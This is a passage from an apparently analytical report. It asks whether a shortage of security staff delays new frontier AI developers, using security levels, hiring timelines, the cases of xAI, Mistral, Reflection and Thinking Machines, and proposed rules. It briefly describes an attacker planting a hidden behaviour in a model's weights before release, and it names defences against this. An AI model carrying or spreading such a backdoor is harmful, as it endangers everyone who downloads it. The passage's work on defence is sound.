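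The head start is also less certain against a state. An intelligence service doesn't have to wait for an open-weight release if it can steal a model or use unreleased ones from its own country's companies. Booz Allen cites reports that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models comparable to its Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. By October, GLM-5.3 was only five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index.

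AI therefore seems to help defenders more than attackers in software that defenders control and can repair at once, and to help attackers more where a repair depends on someone else. This raises the minimum standard for a new developer, because one that does not scan its systems with AI will leave flaws that even a modestly capable attacker can now find. Scanning also gives an intelligence service more reason to bribe an employee or tamper with equipment, so the developer needs its counterintelligence staff more than before.

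### Effects on security employment

It is unclear whether companies that use these tools employ fewer, more or different security staff. Adverts for security staff in general, and for penetration testers in particular, have fallen, which is consistent with automation, but the figures do not separate companies that rely on AI from those that do not. The growth in adverts for AI security engineers suggests that the work is changing. OpenAI says its own staff moved from routine tasks to setting limits for agents, handling exceptions and checking results.

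In the short run, better tools for finding flaws can increase the demand for security staff. OpenAI and Trail of Bits both moved staff from other work to handle the flaws their models found. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that incident responders were under strain after October's wave of critical flaws. A new frontier AI developer hiring at the end of 2026 can therefore expect incident responders to be busy.

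## Testing whether the shortage has kept developers out

Security staffing delays an entrant only if it takes longer than getting chips, power and researchers. A developer that waits two years for a data centre loses nothing by spending one of those years recruiting. It also has a little extra time, because a model's weights are hardly worth stealing in the first weeks of training. Suppose security is ready in month S, the slowest of chips, power and researchers arrives in month B, and training then takes g months to produce weights worth stealing. The delay is

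max(0, S − (B + g)).

A developer with secret training methods has less time than this, because a spy can take those before training starts.

### One timeline at two security levels

The table applies this rule to two well-funded US entrants. Each raises its money in month 0 and vets its own staff.

| Step | Aiming for SL3 | Aiming for SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Security chief hired | Month 3 | Month 4 |
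| Core team complete | Month 9 (24 people) | Month 20 (100 people) |
| Private vetting complete | Month 10 | Month 21 |
| Secure site ready | Month 9 | Month 27 |
| **Protection in operation (S)** | **Month 12** | **Month 33** |
| Chips, power and researchers in place (B) | Month 8 | Month 24 |
| **Weights worth stealing (B + g)** | **Month 12** | **Month 28** |
| Delay caused by security | None | 5 months |

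The SL3 entrant has 200 employees, so it needs RAND's minimum of 24 security staff. It is assumed to make about four hires a month once the chief has started, rent space in an existing data centre and spend two months on testing. The dates for chips and training come from Reflection AI, a start-up that two DeepMind researchers founded in early 2024. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Reflection set out to build frontier models in October 2025, had its training computers running by June 2026 and published its first large model in October 2026. Reflection already had investors and a research team when those 12 months began. A company starting from nothing would probably wait longer for chips, which would give it more time to recruit.

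The SL5 entrant starts in January 2027, so month 36 is the end of 2029. Thiergart and colleagues want frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The case uses their six-month figure and RAND's minimum team size for SL4, since RAND gives no figure for SL5. The other numbers are assumptions: about six hires a month, six months to design the site, 15 months to build it, and two years to get chips and power for a new campus.

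This entrant is five months late because its site is late. The size of the team doesn't cause the delay, since all 100 people are in place six months before the site is ready. Nobody can design the site until the chief and a few specialists in secure buildings and hardware arrive, which the case assumes happens in month 6. If the founders had brought those people with them, the site would be ready in month 21 and protection would start in month 27, a month before it was needed. At SL5, then, these few early hires matter more to the schedule than the rest of the team.

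The result also depends on the pace of hiring. At three people a month, the team would be complete in month 37 and protection would start in about month 44, 16 months late. Anthropic hired counterintelligence staff at about that pace in 2026, although most of an entrant's 100 people would be guards, technicians and ordinary engineers. Government approval of the secure rooms, which the draft standard does not require, could add 12 to 18 months and push the entrant past 2029.

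Chips may delay the entrant aiming for SL5 more than staffing does. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and that Nvidia's security design does not cover physical attacks. If chip makers have not closed these gaps by 2029, even a fully staffed developer will have to wait or find a workaround.

### What happened to five recent entrants

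| Entrant | Founded | First model | Known security hiring | Known lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | November 2023 | Little public information | Leaked access key; alleged theft by an engineer |
| Mistral | 2023 | September 2023 | Little public information | Leaked weights |
| Reflection AI | Early 2024 | October 2026 | Little public information | None reported |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | None so far | Little public information | None reported |
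| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | July 2026 | Security engineers advertised in 2026 | None reported |

None of the five has given up or publicly blamed a delay on a lack of security staff. xAI and the French company Mistral each released a model within months of starting, which was far too little time to build a defence against an intelligence service before the release.

Mistral and xAI both later had security lapses. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed copy of a model's weights. In 2025, an xAI employee accidentally published a key that gave access to unreleased models, and the key kept working for about two months. That August, xAI sued a former engineer, whom it accused of copying trade secrets before taking a job at OpenAI. Nobody has publicly linked a state to any of these incidents, and neither company stopped developing models.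 AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77* lists a new xAI model, Grok 4.5, among the releases of summer 2026.

Poor safety grades have not kept xAI and Mistral out of frontier AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine developers, gave both companies an F. The reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and Mistral had not published a safety framework, the document in which developers usually set out their security commitments. The index covers safety in general and does not measure how hard it is to steal a developer's model weights.

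Thinking Machines Lab, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, comes closest to a direct test. In February, its advertisement *Software Engineer, Security* (2026) offered $350,000 to $475,000 for someone to make the company's products secure by default. The company released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July, and in August its *Software Engineer Security* (2026) advertised the same title and pay again. Either the post was still empty or the company wanted a second person, so it released the model with a security vacancy open or about to open. Thinking Machines Lab offers to sponsor visas for another security post, so that post presumably does not require a US clearance.

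Reflection missed its target for releasing its model, which FutureSearch says was early 2026. The delay was probably due to a lack of computing power, since its main training computers only came online in June. Its workforce grew from about 60 to 230 in under a year, so it does not appear to have struggled to hire.

Safe Superintelligence is harder to interpret. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, the company has roughly 50 employees and $8 billion in funding, but no product, paper or model after more than two years. Its founder, Ilya Sutskever, promised from the start to release nothing before a safe superintelligence, so its silence is not a sign of trouble. In 2025 he told staff and investors that it had the computing power and the team it needed, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*. The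 company seems to take spying seriously. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that job candidates had to leave their phones in a signal-blocking container. But RAND's minimum of 24 security staff for SL3 would equal almost half of the company's workforce.

This record omits founders who decided against starting a company, and companies rarely admit to weak security. Even so, investors have put billions of dollars into several of these start-ups, and they would probably have hesitated if they had thought a shortage of former intelligence officers could stop a launch.

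### What level the established developers have reached

No established developer appears to have reached SL5, so nobody yet requires entrants to meet it, and no law in force or published contract is known to do so. The SL5 Task Force says that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5. It expects that, on the current course, AI will be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

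Estimates of laboratories' present security level are informal. In February 2024 Ladish put most laboratories between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later, in the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart also mentioned an engineer who had taken more than 500 documents on chip design from Google, which many people regard as a leader in security. The two estimates are similar, so the laboratories may have made little progress in between, though each estimate is one person's judgement.

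The developers' own statements are no more ambitious. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security roughly in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) notes that the framework does not specify the measures for each level, because the company expects them to change substantially. When Anthropic strengthened its protection of model weights in May 2025, its policy explicitly excluded protection against state programmes that target the company in particular. Brundage (2026) concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' security claims are accurate.

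An entrant that reaches SL3 in 2027 would therefore be about as secure as the better incumbents were in 2025. The incumbents may have improved since, but they grew large without the protection that the SL5 Standard describes, and a newcomer can still grow without it too.

### Developers that publish their weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer has to keep them secret. Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines all published the weights of their first models, so the record above is weaker evidence about developers that keep their weights private.

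These companies still have things to protect. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines is training more powerful successors to Inkling. The company also runs a service on which customers adapt models, so it presumably holds some of their data. Its research methods stay secret unless it publishes them too.

The weights are also private until release, but usually not for long. Reflection trained its model, Beam, in a four-week run on 10,500 Nvidia chips (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). A spy who copied Beam in September 2026 would have had it a few weeks before everyone else. A better model was also available to download, since the best open-weight model scored 46 on a general index and Beam scored 30.

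Tampering is a more serious threat. An attacker who planted a hidden behaviour in Beam before its release could reach everyone who downloaded it. FutureSearch says Reflection has agreements covering 17 US national laboratories and the Pentagon's classified networks, which would make tampering worthwhile for a state. Reflection therefore needs people to check its training data, control who can change the weights, and sign the released files so users can detect a substitute. It needs far fewer custodians on duty around the clock.

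The exception matters most to small companies. Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up, has 30 employees, according to VentureBeat, so RAND's 24 security staff would nearly double its size. The Decoder reports that Arcee trained a model with around 400 billion parameters in 33 days for roughly $20 million, about half of all the venture capital it had raised. Forty security specialists could also cost roughly $20 million every year, and Arcee could not have afforded both.

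Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to earn money from the model. Under Beam's licence, any cloud company can sell access to it without paying Reflection. FutureSearch's middle forecast is that Reflection will have annual revenue of $60 million at the end of 2027, less than half of what it pays for one month of computing. A company that wants to support itself by selling access to its best model will probably have to keep the weights private.

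### Compared with chips, money and researchers

| Requirement | Example | Effect on the entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Reflection pays $150 million a month | Main computers arrived after the planned release date |
| Money | Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion | Less than the full cost of its main computing contract |
| Researchers | Thinking Machines lost several to OpenAI | Released its first model six months later; any delay is unknown |
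| Security staff | 40 specialists at $20 million a year | No public sign of delay |

Reflection will pay $150 million a month for computing from July 2026 through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). The total of $6.3 billion is more than the company has raised so far, though either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. At that rate, Reflection spends as much on computing in four days as 40 security specialists would cost in a year. Even this may not be enough to reach the frontier, where a new generation of models requires training runs that cost billions of dollars and use several hundred megawatts of computing, according to FutureSearch (2026).

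Losing researchers can hurt a start-up quickly. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes how a group of key employees left Thinking Machines for OpenAI within about a week. To release a model, a developer needs people who know how to train it but doesn't need a counterintelligence team.

Security would be a far bigger barrier if SL5 cost as much in total as Ladish estimates. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he guessed that it would take about a third of a company's budget. For a developer spending $3 billion a year, that is $1 billion, or 50 times the cost of the 40 specialists. Most of it would have to pay for buildings, hardware, research and slower work, so a shortage of money would be more of an obstacle than a shortage of staff.

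The shortage is a barrier in Bain's sense, though a much lower one than chips. It is at most a slight barrier in Stigler's sense, because the costs that fall only on entrants are small. One of these costs is the extra cash entrants pay recruits who distrust unlisted shares, but this applies to researchers too, so it is not specific to security staff.

### Will the shortage matter more later?

The shortage could still keep developers out, because the entrants have not yet reached the point at which a state would spend the most to steal from them. FutureSearch's middle forecasts are that Safe Superintelligence will have a frontier model in April 2031 and Reflection in October 2031. If the SL5 Task Force meets its target, incumbents will by then have had the ability to switch on SL5 for about two years. The security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic contributed to the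 draft standard, so the incumbents are already familiar with it. Governments and large customers might then refuse to deal with a developer whose security falls short of SL5.

Governments have already shown that they will act suddenly. Tech Policy Press describes a US scheme in which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release, without published criteria. RAND has outlined several ways to enforce security, including compulsory standards for developers of high-risk models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* goes further and proposes a minimum of roughly SL4, including for models that a company uses only internally. If such a rule gave ten developers one year to find ten experienced defenders each, then on the low estimate of supply they could need everyone who becomes available that year.

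OpenAI's conduct suggests that security concerns can delay even an incumbent. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August after the model reached a critical level of hacking ability in tests. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lieu, reports that the company also halted some internal activities involving a new model. OpenAI did not blame a staff shortage, and Epoch AI was testing GPT-6 Astra by October. A newcomer with fewer security staff might have needed longer to add the extra controls.

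The opposing argument is that new developers will be able to rent most of what they need. Reflection trains its models at a data centre owned by SpaceX, and Axios mentions similar agreements involving Anthropic and Google. If the owner of such a site built it to the SL5 Standard, one set of guards, inspectors and building specialists could serve several developers. Each developer would still need its own custodians and insider-threat team, but would not have to find designers of secure sites, whose late arrival caused the whole delay in the SL5 case.

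Competition also discourages incumbents from setting a standard that newcomers can't meet. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-minded company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would put it under pressure. US policy has also moved in the entrants' favour. In August 2026 the White House exempted American open-weight models from security reviews before release, according to FutureSearch.

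The case for a tighter shortage depends heavily on a rule that does not yet exist and on how far ahead it is announced. The SL5 entrant in the timeline needs 33 months, so three years' notice would be just enough. With one year's notice, the entrant would be shut out for almost two years, while an incumbent that had already built its site and hired its team could comply in six months.
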